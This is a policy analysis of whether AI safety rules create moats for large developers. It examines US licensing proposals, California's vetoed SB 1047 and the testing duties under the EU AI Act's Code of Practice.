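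*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes licensing the regulators instead of the developers. A government would set the results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them, and each developer would have to buy the services of one. A challenger turned away by one regulator could try another, so no single official would control entry. The risk is that private regulators would compete hardest for the incumbents, their biggest customers. Clark works for an incumbent, Anthropic, though he and Hadfield first published the idea in 2019, before Anthropic existed.

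### How the proposal ended

Congress never passed a licensing law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the threshold of 10^26 operations, but only to require developers to report to the government, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Any effect of licensing on competitors is therefore hypothetical. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek, which later built leading or nearly leading models, all started in 2023. A US licensing requirement would have applied to xAI, and to the other two at least when they offered their models in the United States.

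The R Street Institute reports that since 2023 the technical lead has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent. It sees such competition as a reason for incumbents to seek protection. The same figures show that incumbents either did not obtain that protection or did not need it to keep growing.

On 8 May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate for a hearing on competition with China. Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from his 2023 testimony. According to The Washington Post, he said it would be "disastrous" for America's lead if companies needed government approval to release powerful AI. In 2023 he had asked for such a licence, though only for models more capable than those available then, and such models were on sale by 2025.

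The reversal casts doubt on the sincerity of the 2023 testimony, since the models had come closer to the danger that was supposed to justify a licence. But it doesn't prove that OpenAI originally asked for licensing to build a moat. OpenAI was also lobbying to soften the European Union's rules in 2023, and by 2025 an American licence would have done little to protect it from Chinese developers or from rivals as rich as Google. A company seeking a moat might have dropped the idea for that reason, but a company might also have dropped it because it feared delays to its own releases or wanted to please a new government. In 2026 OpenAI called for binding tests, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release.

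## California's SB 1047 and the charge of regulatory capture

California's SB 1047 gave critics a complete bill to examine, whereas the licensing proposals of 2023 had left them guessing what a law would contain. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and hire outside auditors, and it would have made developers liable for some disasters. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

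Many opponents called SB 1047 an attempt at regulatory capture by the large AI companies, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill. Yet OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. The accusation came in more than one version, which need separate answers because the bill would have treated a start-up that trained its own model very differently from one that built on one of Meta's free models.

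### What the bill required

The final version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing would have cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of that computation, according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

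Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, had its own threshold. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, a summer 2024 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, put the cost of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million. At that price, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $30 million, so a company could at first have spent well over $10 million on fine-tuning without becoming the new model's developer.

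A developer's duties followed the life of the model:

1. Before training, it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol that included a testing procedure.
2. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", add safeguards, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model.
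3. After release, it had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours and file a yearly statement of compliance.

The bill also required the developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026. The auditor would check whether the developer had complied and could recommend changes, but could not block a release.

Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from actions by a model that would be crimes if a person took them. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

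The shutdown duty covered only training runs and copies the developer controlled, so Meta would not have needed a way to switch off a model on a stranger's computer. But a developer also had to test for risks that later modifications could create and take reasonable care to keep altered copies, including those outside its control, from causing critical harm.

If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model whose training computation cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. A court could also award damages and order a developer to stop, even before any harm occurred.

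A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider whether its protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of companies with similarly powerful models. This clause deserves more attention than opponents gave it, because it could have made incumbents' own practices the legal standard, the danger Dickinson describes. A challenger that had just trained its first covered model might have looked careless beside companies with much larger safety teams. The bill softened this effect by making the comparison relevant but not conclusive.

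### How the bill changed

The California Legislature lists ten amended versions of the bill between 20 March and 22 August 2024. The Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. According to Understanding AI, that version covered any model trained with 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computation in 2024. Better algorithms would have brought ever cheaper models under the law. When the bill moved to the Assembly, Wiener greatly narrowed it by dropping the performance test, and he added the $100 million floor.

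Some changes made the bill stricter. In June the Assembly's privacy committee removed an exemption for developers who could give assurance, before training a model, that it would have no dangerous abilities. The California Chamber of Commerce had called this exemption useless, since a developer can't examine a model that doesn't exist yet. The committee's version also required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before releasing a covered model.

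The committee insisted that the bill did not create a licensing regime. But a compulsory certificate would have given auditors something close to a licensing official's power, and a challenger unable to find an auditor could not have released its model. The August amendments removed that power:

| Provision | Before the August amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for fine-tuned models | 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
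| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Outside audits | Certificate required before release, from 2028 | Yearly audit from 2026, no certificate |
| Civil penalties for poor safety measures | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Yearly statement to the state | Signed under penalty of perjury | Signed, with no mention of perjury |
| Shutdown duty | Covered models, plus altered copies the developer controlled | Only models and copies the developer controlled |
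| Pricing | Public price lists and a ban on unlawful discrimination | No pricing rules |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division under a board | An existing agency and a nine-member board |

Lovely reports in *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* that these changes won over at least one opponent, the think-tank fellow Samuel Hammond, who called the result "a very reasonable bill". Most organised opponents still opposed it. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, and its allies wrote in a joint veto request that the amendments had addressed only peripheral parts of the problem.

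### Who made the accusation

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the most detailed case in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. The venture capital firm argued that large software companies have "armies of lawyers" to handle compliance, whereas start-ups would have to hire expensive outside counsel. It predicted that the market would become more concentrated, to the benefit of "big tech". The firm held investments in nearly 100 AI developers, so it had a financial interest in the matter as well as an objection in principle.

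CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) quotes a letter from the start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warning that SB 1047's vague language could "kill California tech". Wagner, another investor, said in *California's Effort to Regulate AI Would Stifle Innovation* (2024) that the bill could hamper competition. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which publish or host open software and models, supported the bill's goals but worried about its effect on the open-source community. CalChamber (2024) reported another letter opposing the bill, from AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California, and Stanford.

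These critics made different predictions. Some thought start-ups would have to comply with the bill themselves. Others accepted that most start-ups were exempt but expected the thresholds to cover them later. Open-source developers worried most about companies that would stay exempt but lose the free models they depended on.

### Start-ups and the $100 million floor

Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the training costs of even early-stage start-ups "routinely exceed" $100 million. Its evidence was that many AI start-ups, including several it had backed, had raised more than that from investors. But the bill's $100 million threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, not to a company's funding. A start-up could raise $300 million, spend $80 million on each of three models and remain exempt. A model that cost $100 million was covered only if it also passed the threshold of 10^26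 operations.

The firm also claimed that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way. This was wrong even for the version it was discussing. The main duties fell on the "developer", which the bill defined as whoever trained the model or fine-tuned it above the threshold. If a start-up made smaller changes, the original developer stayed responsible. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, a supporter's explanation of the bill, accordingly put the spending thresholds first, as the "One Thing To Know".

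Wiener overstated the opposite case when he said that the bill "doesn't cover startups". It had no exemption for startups or nonprofits, so a young company with a large enough training budget would have had the same duties as Google.

The testing costs given earlier allow a rough estimate of how heavy those duties would have been. The full programme of about $3.5 million would have added at most 3.5 percent to the cost of training a covered model from scratch. The percentage would have been highest for a company that had just crossed the fine-tuning threshold. Such a company would have spent about $30 million on computing at 2024 prices, so the full programme would have added nearly 12 percent and the basic one about 3 percent. Anthropic thought that fine-tuning on this scale was rare. These percentages leave out legal advice, which was Andreessen Horowitz's main concern, but legal fees would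 have had to be several times the cost of the tests to stop a company with $100 million to spend on one model.

The bill's direct coverage therefore gives little support to the charge of regulatory capture. The bill would have burdened a well-funded challenger somewhat more than an incumbent, but it would not have applied to the far larger number of companies that could not have afforded to comply.

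### The fear that thresholds would move

The second prediction had a better basis in the bill's early drafts. The performance test in the Senate's version would eventually have covered cheaper models, and officials could have changed the computing threshold. Andreessen Horowitz compared the danger to the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern smartphone.

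By August the comparison with a supercomputer rule that ends up covering smartphones no longer fitted, because the bill had a $100 million cost floor that would rise with inflation. From 2027 a state agency could revise the computing thresholds every year, with the board's approval, but it could not change the floor. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run of 10^26 operations that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost $25 million in 2028, and its developer would be exempt whatever computing threshold the agency chose.

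The joint letter in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* objected that the amended bill let the agency revise definitions. The agency could revise the number of operations, but the $100 million cost floor, which only the legislature could lower, limited the effect of any revision. Understanding AI saw the opposite risk, that developers would learn to build powerful models for less than $100 million and the law would cover nothing.

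Andreessen Horowitz also misapplied the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. The threshold concerned computation spent on fine-tuning a covered model, and no covered model existed yet. The firm instead counted models by the computation used to train them from scratch. It found at least three above the threshold and expected the number to at least triple within a year.

### The free models that start-ups build on

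The indirect version of the accusation is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require the bill to cover any small companies. Many start-ups cannot afford to train a model, so they adapt one whose weights a large company has published, such as Meta's Llama. If the bill led Meta to stop publishing its best models, those start-ups would have to use weaker ones or pay a company like OpenAI for access. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, warned that start-ups would lose access to advanced models and that reliance on proprietary systems would grow.

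Testing is a mostly fixed cost, but the cost of access rises with every customer a start-up serves, just as the small coal mines' costs rose with every ton. Sellers of closed models could gain even if no competitor closed, because their rivals would have to charge more and some of those rivals would become their customers.

Meta had reason to hesitate, because anyone who downloads Llama can fine-tune away its safeguards. The Assembly committee's own analysis showed how little effort this might take. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), according to leaked figures. OpenAI said that fine-tuning begins to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of that amount. Yet the bill left the original developer responsible until someone else had used nearly a third of the bill's threshold computation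 on the model. The committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible".

The fine-tuning threshold set how much a start-up could alter a model before responsibility passed from the publisher to the start-up. A higher threshold would protect start-ups but leave publishers responsible for more heavily altered copies, so no choice would have pleased everyone. The $10 million condition that legislators added in August protected small companies from direct coverage but may have made publishers more cautious.

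The final text also confusingly defined a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the duty to prevent harm from derivatives would not have covered cheaply altered copies, which are the most likely to have lost their safeguards. This looks like a drafting mistake. A publisher could not have relied on it, because the duty to test for the effects of later modifications had no such limit.

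CCIA and its allies overstated SB 1047 when they described it as holding developers liable for "any potential harm" from a model built on theirs. A developer that had taken reasonable care would have had a defence, and the state could collect penalties only after harm or an imminent threat. But nobody knew what reasonable care meant for a model that its developer can't recall. Understanding AI compares the problem to making truck manufacturers certify that nobody will turn a truck into a bomb. It was unclear whether a court would have let Meta argue that a model's defensive uses outweighed its use in one attack. Given that doubt and the chance of damages above $500 million, a cautious lawyer would have advised Meta to keep the weights private.

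Some supporters accepted this outcome. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the guide to the bill, told Understanding AI that if SB 1047 stopped such releases, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". His argument holds for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, because preventing that would justify the lost competition. It is much weaker for a model whose worst likely use is ordinary crime, and in 2024 nobody could say with confidence which kind the next Llama would be.

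The effect on start-ups would probably have been gradual. Llama 3.1, the most powerful open-weight model when Meta released it in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold. Models already published would have remained available, and many products work well with smaller models. Start-ups could also have turned to foreign models. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told CalMatters that three of the six best open models already came from China, and predicted that Chinese models would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. By 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, although the bill had never become law. Access to good foreign models would have limited how much American sellers of closed models gained from Meta's withdrawal.

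### What the large developers wrote

Those sellers did not act as if they expected to gain. On 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. It argued that the federal government should handle national security dangers such as biological weapons, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that the company had not criticised "a single provision" of the bill.

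OpenAI's letter offers little support for the suspicion that the company was holding out for a national law that would give it a stronger moat. The three bills in Congress that it praised would have backed the government's AI Safety Institute, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required developers to test anything. The company was asking California not to regulate frontier models, fifteen months after it had asked the Senate to introduce licences.

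Google warned in a letter quoted by CalMatters that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI development. Meta's complaint was closer to the moat accusation. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes its June letter, in which the company objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and said that the bill would discourage "a key avenue for small businesses and startups to compete". Meta also pointed out that no accepted benchmarks existed for the tests the bill required. Although Meta was a very large company, its interests overlapped with those of small companies on open weights.

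The best-known supporter from the industry was Elon Musk, whose company xAI was barely a year old. According to Astral Codex Ten, xAI also backed the bill. The charge of regulatory capture implies that xAI should have opposed the bill, since it was a rich newcomer that the bill would have covered. Musk had warned about AI for years, and Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, led the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm was one of the bill's three sponsors. A company that is behind may also benefit from a rule that slows the leaders, but there is no evidence that this was Musk's reason. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent researchers, also supported the bill.

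This pattern of support and opposition fits the economic theory better than it fits the charge of regulatory capture. SB 1047 exempted nearly every small developer, and covered firms gain nothing from a rule that doesn't push their competitors out of the market. They could expect to pay for tests, audits and lawyers while their smaller rivals paid nothing, so most of the covered companies lobbied against the bill.

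The large developers' opposition to SB 1047 is better evidence of what they wanted than of how the bill would have affected them. American drug companies fought the 1962 law, and the largest of them still benefited from it. OpenAI and Google could likewise have gained customers if the bill had stopped Meta from publishing its best models.

### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic is the incumbent whose position comes closest to fitting the charge of regulatory capture, but accounts of that position conflict. Astral Codex Ten says the company "dithered" and ultimately came out in support of the bill, while Anthropic's own letters are more guarded.

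On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators made all of its proposed changes. It objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to penalise a company for inadequate safety measures before any harm had occurred. It argued that the science was too new for officials to know which measures worked. Anthropic wanted the law to require each company to write and publish its own safety protocol, to punish false statements about the protocol, and to hold the company liable if a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

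Anthropic is best described as leaning towards the final version of SB 1047 without endorsing it. After the August amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. It never asked him to sign. It still disliked the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, and worried that state rules for auditors could draw audits away from the core safety questions. A year later, when it endorsed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, Anthropic referred to the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued" the earlier effort.

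Yandle's advice to look at the details is useful here, because the July letter shows which clauses an incumbent wanted to change:

| Anthropic's request | Who would have benefited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allow officials only to raise the computing threshold | Challengers near the threshold | Officials could move it either way |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever was greater | Companies that fine-tune | Legislators adopted the $10 million figure |
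| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | All covered developers | Abolished, with some powers moved to another agency |
| Drop the rules on pricing | Sellers of models and cloud computing | Dropped |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Cloud companies and developers who rent from them | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents, not 72 hours | All covered developers | Kept at 72 hours |

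Most of these requests would have eased the law's burden on everyone it covered. The first would have especially helped challengers by letting officials exempt more of them as the technology advanced, but never fewer. A company trying to build a moat by having the law cover its challengers would have asked for the opposite.

Anthropic's request to remove the pricing clause looks more self-interested. The clause, in an earlier version of the bill, would have required developers to publish uniform prices for access to their models and barred anticompetitive conduct in setting them. A start-up that both bought access from an incumbent and competed with it might have valued that protection. Anthropic argued, correctly, that the clause had nothing to do with preventing catastrophes, and also that it might distort the market. Removing it still spared large developers, including Anthropic, an obligation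 and left their smaller customers with less protection.

Anthropic also said that, in its experience, such protocols were a "reasonable burden" for any company able to train a covered model. Andreessen Horowitz could have cited that as proof that the bill required little of incumbents that they weren't already doing. But the remark applies to every company above the $100 million floor, and the companies that could not have borne the burden were exempt.

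### Whether an incumbent would want liability

Lovely offers a general reason to doubt that established companies were behind SB 1047. A licensing system might help them, but "no firm wants to be exposed to more liability". A licence keeps competitors out and places little burden on its holder once granted, whereas liability threatens the company that bears it without keeping anyone out.

The economics mostly support this. Suppose every million users add a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of a $500 million disaster for which a careless developer would have to pay. The expected cost is $5,000 a year per million users, or $2.5 million for an incumbent with 500 million users and $25,000 for a challenger with five million. Unlike a fixed compliance cost, this cost grows in proportion to the number of users, so it gives the larger firm no advantage. A small firm may even worry less, because a court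 can't collect $500 million from a company worth $50 million.

One weakness in the argument is that Anthropic did ask for liability. The core of its July proposal was shared liability after a catastrophe, even when a downstream user had helped cause it. Anthropic wanted this to replace enforcement by officials, which it disliked more, and not to add to its exposure. Still, an incumbent can prefer liability to the alternatives.

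The other weakness is that liability burdens some ways of selling AI more than others. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer and fix faults. It also earns money from each user, which helps offset the risk. A company that publishes its weights can do none of these things after release, and earns nothing from most of the people who download them. Liability for what downstream users do therefore costs open-weight publishers more, whatever their size, and could favour closed incumbents over Meta. Anthropic, which sells only closed models, defended its proposal on safety grounds. It argued that AI systems can learn to refuse destructive requests, so their developers have a duty that a laptop manufacturer does not. That reasoning holds for a model on the developer's servers but is weaker for one that a stranger can retrain.

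Lovely's argument is a good reply to the claim that incumbents wanted the bill to burden start-ups directly, but a weaker one to the worry about open weights, where the harm to competition would have come from liability.

### The veto

The final bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His main stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and so might give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models could be equally or more dangerous, and that the bill might also curtail useful innovation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reproduces a passage in which he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis"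 of what AI systems can do.

Newsom's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the charge that the bill would give large developers a moat. He faulted the bill for sparing small models, but that exemption protected small companies from its costs. A law that followed his objection would have reached developers with far less money, so it would have been more likely to entrench the large ones. Astral Codex Ten remarks that nobody on either side of the debate had opposed the bill for regulating too little.

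The bill's supporters suspected that Newsom vetoed it because of lobbying. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California had urged a veto, as had Nancy Pelosi. Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021, reportedly lobbied against the bill. None of this proves that donors decided the matter, and Newsom may have believed his own arguments. But if regulatory capture affected SB 1047 at all, the evidence points to an industry defeating a rule rather than incumbents obtaining one.

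After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a different approach. Its report came out in June 2025, and Wiener used its recommendations in SB 53.

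## The European Union's rules and the state of the art clause

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Act requires methods "reflecting the state of the art" but doesn't specify what the tests must contain, so the burden can grow without a new law. The companies with the largest safety teams help decide what counts as the state of the art.

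### What the Act and the Code require

The Act's testing duties cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities are among the most advanced and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. This threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 1047, and the Act sets no minimum training cost. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that the Commission can change the criteria as technology develops, and that a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

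The duty, set out in a few lines reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Independent experts drafted it over nine months with comments from developers and civil society. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the part on testing and a statement by the experts who led the drafting.

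The Code requires developers to examine at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and manipulation of large populations. The main steps are these:

1. Before release, the developer runs "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. It gives its testers enough computing power and time, which for most methods means at least 20 working days.
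2. Qualified outside evaluators also test the model, unless an exception applies.
3. The developer decides whether the risks are acceptable under criteria it has written itself. It sends its reasons and results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
4. After release, the developer monitors the model and gives outside evaluators free access to it. It updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed.

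A developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so none of this amounts to a licence. The office can step in afterwards. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office can demand information, test a model itself, require new safeguards, fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or have a model withdrawn.

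The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendments postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, but *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, finds that they rolled back nothing already in force. The testing duties for general-purpose models therefore remained.

### Who gets relief

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations, which covered a handful of models when the Act passed, might cover hundreds within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, add measures of capability, or let developers contest their classification quickly and easily.

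This matters more than the details of the tests because computing prices fall. Suppose 10^25 operations cost $30 million in 2024 and the price of computing halves every two years. A model at the threshold would then cost $7.5 million to train in 2028. The full testing programme, estimated earlier at about $3.5 million, would add nearly half to the cost of training, compared with 12 percent in 2024. SB 1047's $100 million floor would have exempted such a model.

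The Act and the Code offer several kinds of relief, but most of it concerns paperwork or outside review:

| Situation | What the developer can skip or simplify | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Small or mid-sized company | Some detail in reports and some management structures | Internal and external evaluation |
| Open-source model without systemic risk | Technical documentation for officials and business customers | Copyright policy and a summary of training data |
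| Open-source model with systemic risk | Nothing under the open-source exemption | All testing duties |
| Model similar to one already judged safe | External evaluation, six-monthly updates and published summaries | Risk identification and benchmark tests |
| Model weaker than one with public weights | Protection of the weights against theft | All testing duties |
| No qualified evaluator available | External evaluation | Internal evaluation, with allowance for the added uncertainty |

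The Act's open-source exemption appears in the European Commission's *Article 53*. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows that the drafters did not extend the exemption to models with systemic risk.

The Digital Omnibus extended the Act's help for small companies to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and either up to €150 million in yearly sales or up to €129 million in assets. A start-up with expensive chips but few customers can therefore qualify. It may write a shorter report, put one director in charge of risk instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. It still has to run state-of-the-art tests, which are likely to cost a small developer more than the paperwork.

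The rule on similar models is more useful, but it helps established developers most. To use it, a developer must compare its new model with a "safe reference model" that was on sale before the Code appeared or has since passed a full assessment. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know the reference model well, which the Code presumes for a company's own models. An incumbent releasing a cheaper version of last year's product therefore already has a reference model.

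A newcomer releasing its first model has no earlier model of its own to use as a reference. It could use another developer's model if it had all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. An open-weight model might qualify if its publisher had also disclosed enough about its training and safeguards. Whether newcomers can use this exemption may therefore depend on how much the publishers of open-weight models disclose.

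The exception for a failed search partly addresses the worry that a challenger might never find an evaluator. The first draft of the Code, as quoted by The Decoder, called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by bodies such as the AI Office and third parties. Under the final text, a developer whose search fails can proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and promptly contacted any evaluators it found. A search of that length followed by 20 working days of testing would take about eight weeks, but a developer that started during training could avoid most of the delay.

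### How the state of the art can rise

The Code separates "best practice" from the "state of the art". Best practice means the methods "accepted amongst providers" of models with systemic risk as the best available at the time. The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A university or nonprofit could advance that forefront, but incumbents have the strongest models to test and large budgets for testing them.

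Nobody has to lobby for the standard to rise. It could happen as follows:

1. A leading developer adopts a demanding test and publishes the method.
2. Other large developers copy it or help pay for it. If the Code covers only about ten companies, three or four of them are already a large share.
3. Officials and outside evaluators see the test in those companies' reports and begin to expect it. On request, a developer must justify its choice of method, so a company that uses a cheaper one has to explain why.
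4. A company entering the market has to match the test or show that something simpler is good enough.

The rule can also affect models already on sale. A developer must update its report and repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for release no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include developments that "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods". A new test published by one company could therefore require another to reassess a model it has already released.

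Publicity adds to the pressure. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and China's DeepSeek and Alibaba, with the Code's requirements. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, describes how OpenAI explained shortly before enforcement began how its work fit the Code. Such explanations are normal for a regulated company, but they also give officials a ready example of compliance, which is how Dickinson expects a large firm's habits to become the standard for everyone. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the safety chapter may also shape what other countries expect of leading developers.

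### A biology trial as an example

The voluntary 2025 trial that tested whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology cost $1.9 million, which shows how expensive evaluations could become. The Code mentions such "human uplift studies" as one example of an evaluation method, alongside question sets, benchmarks and red-teaming, and a developer can choose other methods.

Suppose three leading developers start including a new trial in their report on each major model. They could argue, correctly, that written tests reveal less than they used to. A challenger then submits a report based on written tests alone. The Code requires "external validity", or evidence that a test predicts behaviour outside the test setting, so the AI Office asks the challenger how it knows that its results hold in a real laboratory. The challenger would struggle to answer because the 2025 trial cast doubt on written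 scores.

Repeating the 2025 trial might not satisfy the office either. The Code lists adequate sample size and statistical power as signs of a sound evaluation, and that trial was too small. It had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Raising that chance to 80 percent, a common target in research, would require roughly three to four times as many participants. If costs rose in proportion, the larger trial would cost between $5.7 million and $7.6 million, which is less than 1 percent of the cost of a $1 billion model but 19 to 25 percent of the cost of a $30 million one.

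So far only the voluntary trial has happened, and the rest is a prediction. The cost estimate is also on the high side, since much of a trial's cost is fixed and developers could share it. But the example shows how a series of reasonable safety arguments could lead to a requirement that only large companies can easily meet.

### What keeps the standard down

A developer can use a less advanced method if that method "conclusively" rules out the risk, so a challenger whose model fails at basic laboratory planning should not need a trial with hundreds of people. The Code also says that scrutiny should be proportionate to the danger. This protects developers of weak models better than small developers, because a small company with a highly capable model poses much the same danger as a large company with one.

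Meeting the state of the art can also become cheaper. The Code says that more efficient methods deserve wider adoption if they work at least as well, and it encourages developers to share tests and equipment. METR (2025) has put a template for the safety framework that the Code requires into the public domain, which spares a newcomer some of the legal and drafting work. The template doesn't reduce the larger expense of running the tests, but shared tests could.

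Officials can limit the influence of incumbents by publishing their own interpretation of the rules. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) does this for the duty to assign responsibility for risk within a company. It interprets the duty in light of proportionality, compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a checklist. Comparing with other industries makes officials less dependent on what the largest AI developers do. However, the report deals with management, where such comparisons are easy to find, whereas no older industry has an established test for whether a chatbot helps someone build a virus.

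The AI Office has also started to define who can act as an outside evaluator. In July 2026, the Office and experts from 19 organisations discussed a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Clear criteria could help a challenger find an acceptable evaluator that the incumbents don't already use, but criteria that are too strict will worsen the shortage of evaluators.

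Formal technical standards would remove more of the uncertainty. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet asked Europe's standards bodies to write them for general-purpose models. Only these standards, not the Code, create a legal presumption that a company complies. Until they exist, a challenger can follow the Code carefully and still not know whether its tests were good enough. A standard would give challengers a fixed target, though incumbents could afford to send more experts to the committees that write it.

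The AI Office may lack the staff to assess every new method itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Officials short of time might raise the standard by copying what the leading companies do, or lower it by accepting weak reports without checking them.

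The leading developer's own interests are probably the strongest limit at present. A company that makes a test part of the state of the art will have to run it on its own models, probably before anyone else does. As the earlier three-developer example showed, a fixed cost benefits the leader only if it drives out or keeps out a competitor. If the covered companies are mostly rich, a trial costing a few million dollars will remove none of them, and the leader will have raised its own costs without gaining anything. A purely commercial developer might therefore prefer to keep a demanding method private, which would also deprive others of useful safety research.

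This limit is weaker for a company that already runs the test and would keep running it without a rule. The requirement would add little to its costs and take away only its freedom to stop. The limit would also weaken if the threshold stayed at 10^25 operations while training became cheaper. The Act would then cover developers that an added cost of a few million dollars could push out of the market, and a company could start to profit from setting a high standard. Raising the threshold would prevent this without making the tests less demanding for the most capable models.

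### Who asked for what

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Parliament and the member states added one during negotiations, and developers lobbied over its contents. In lobbying that became public in 2023, OpenAI sought lighter duties, arguing that a general-purpose model was not high-risk merely because someone could use it for a high-risk purpose. The licensing it proposed to the U.S. Senate that year was for more powerful future models, whereas the European rules threatened to cover products it already sold.

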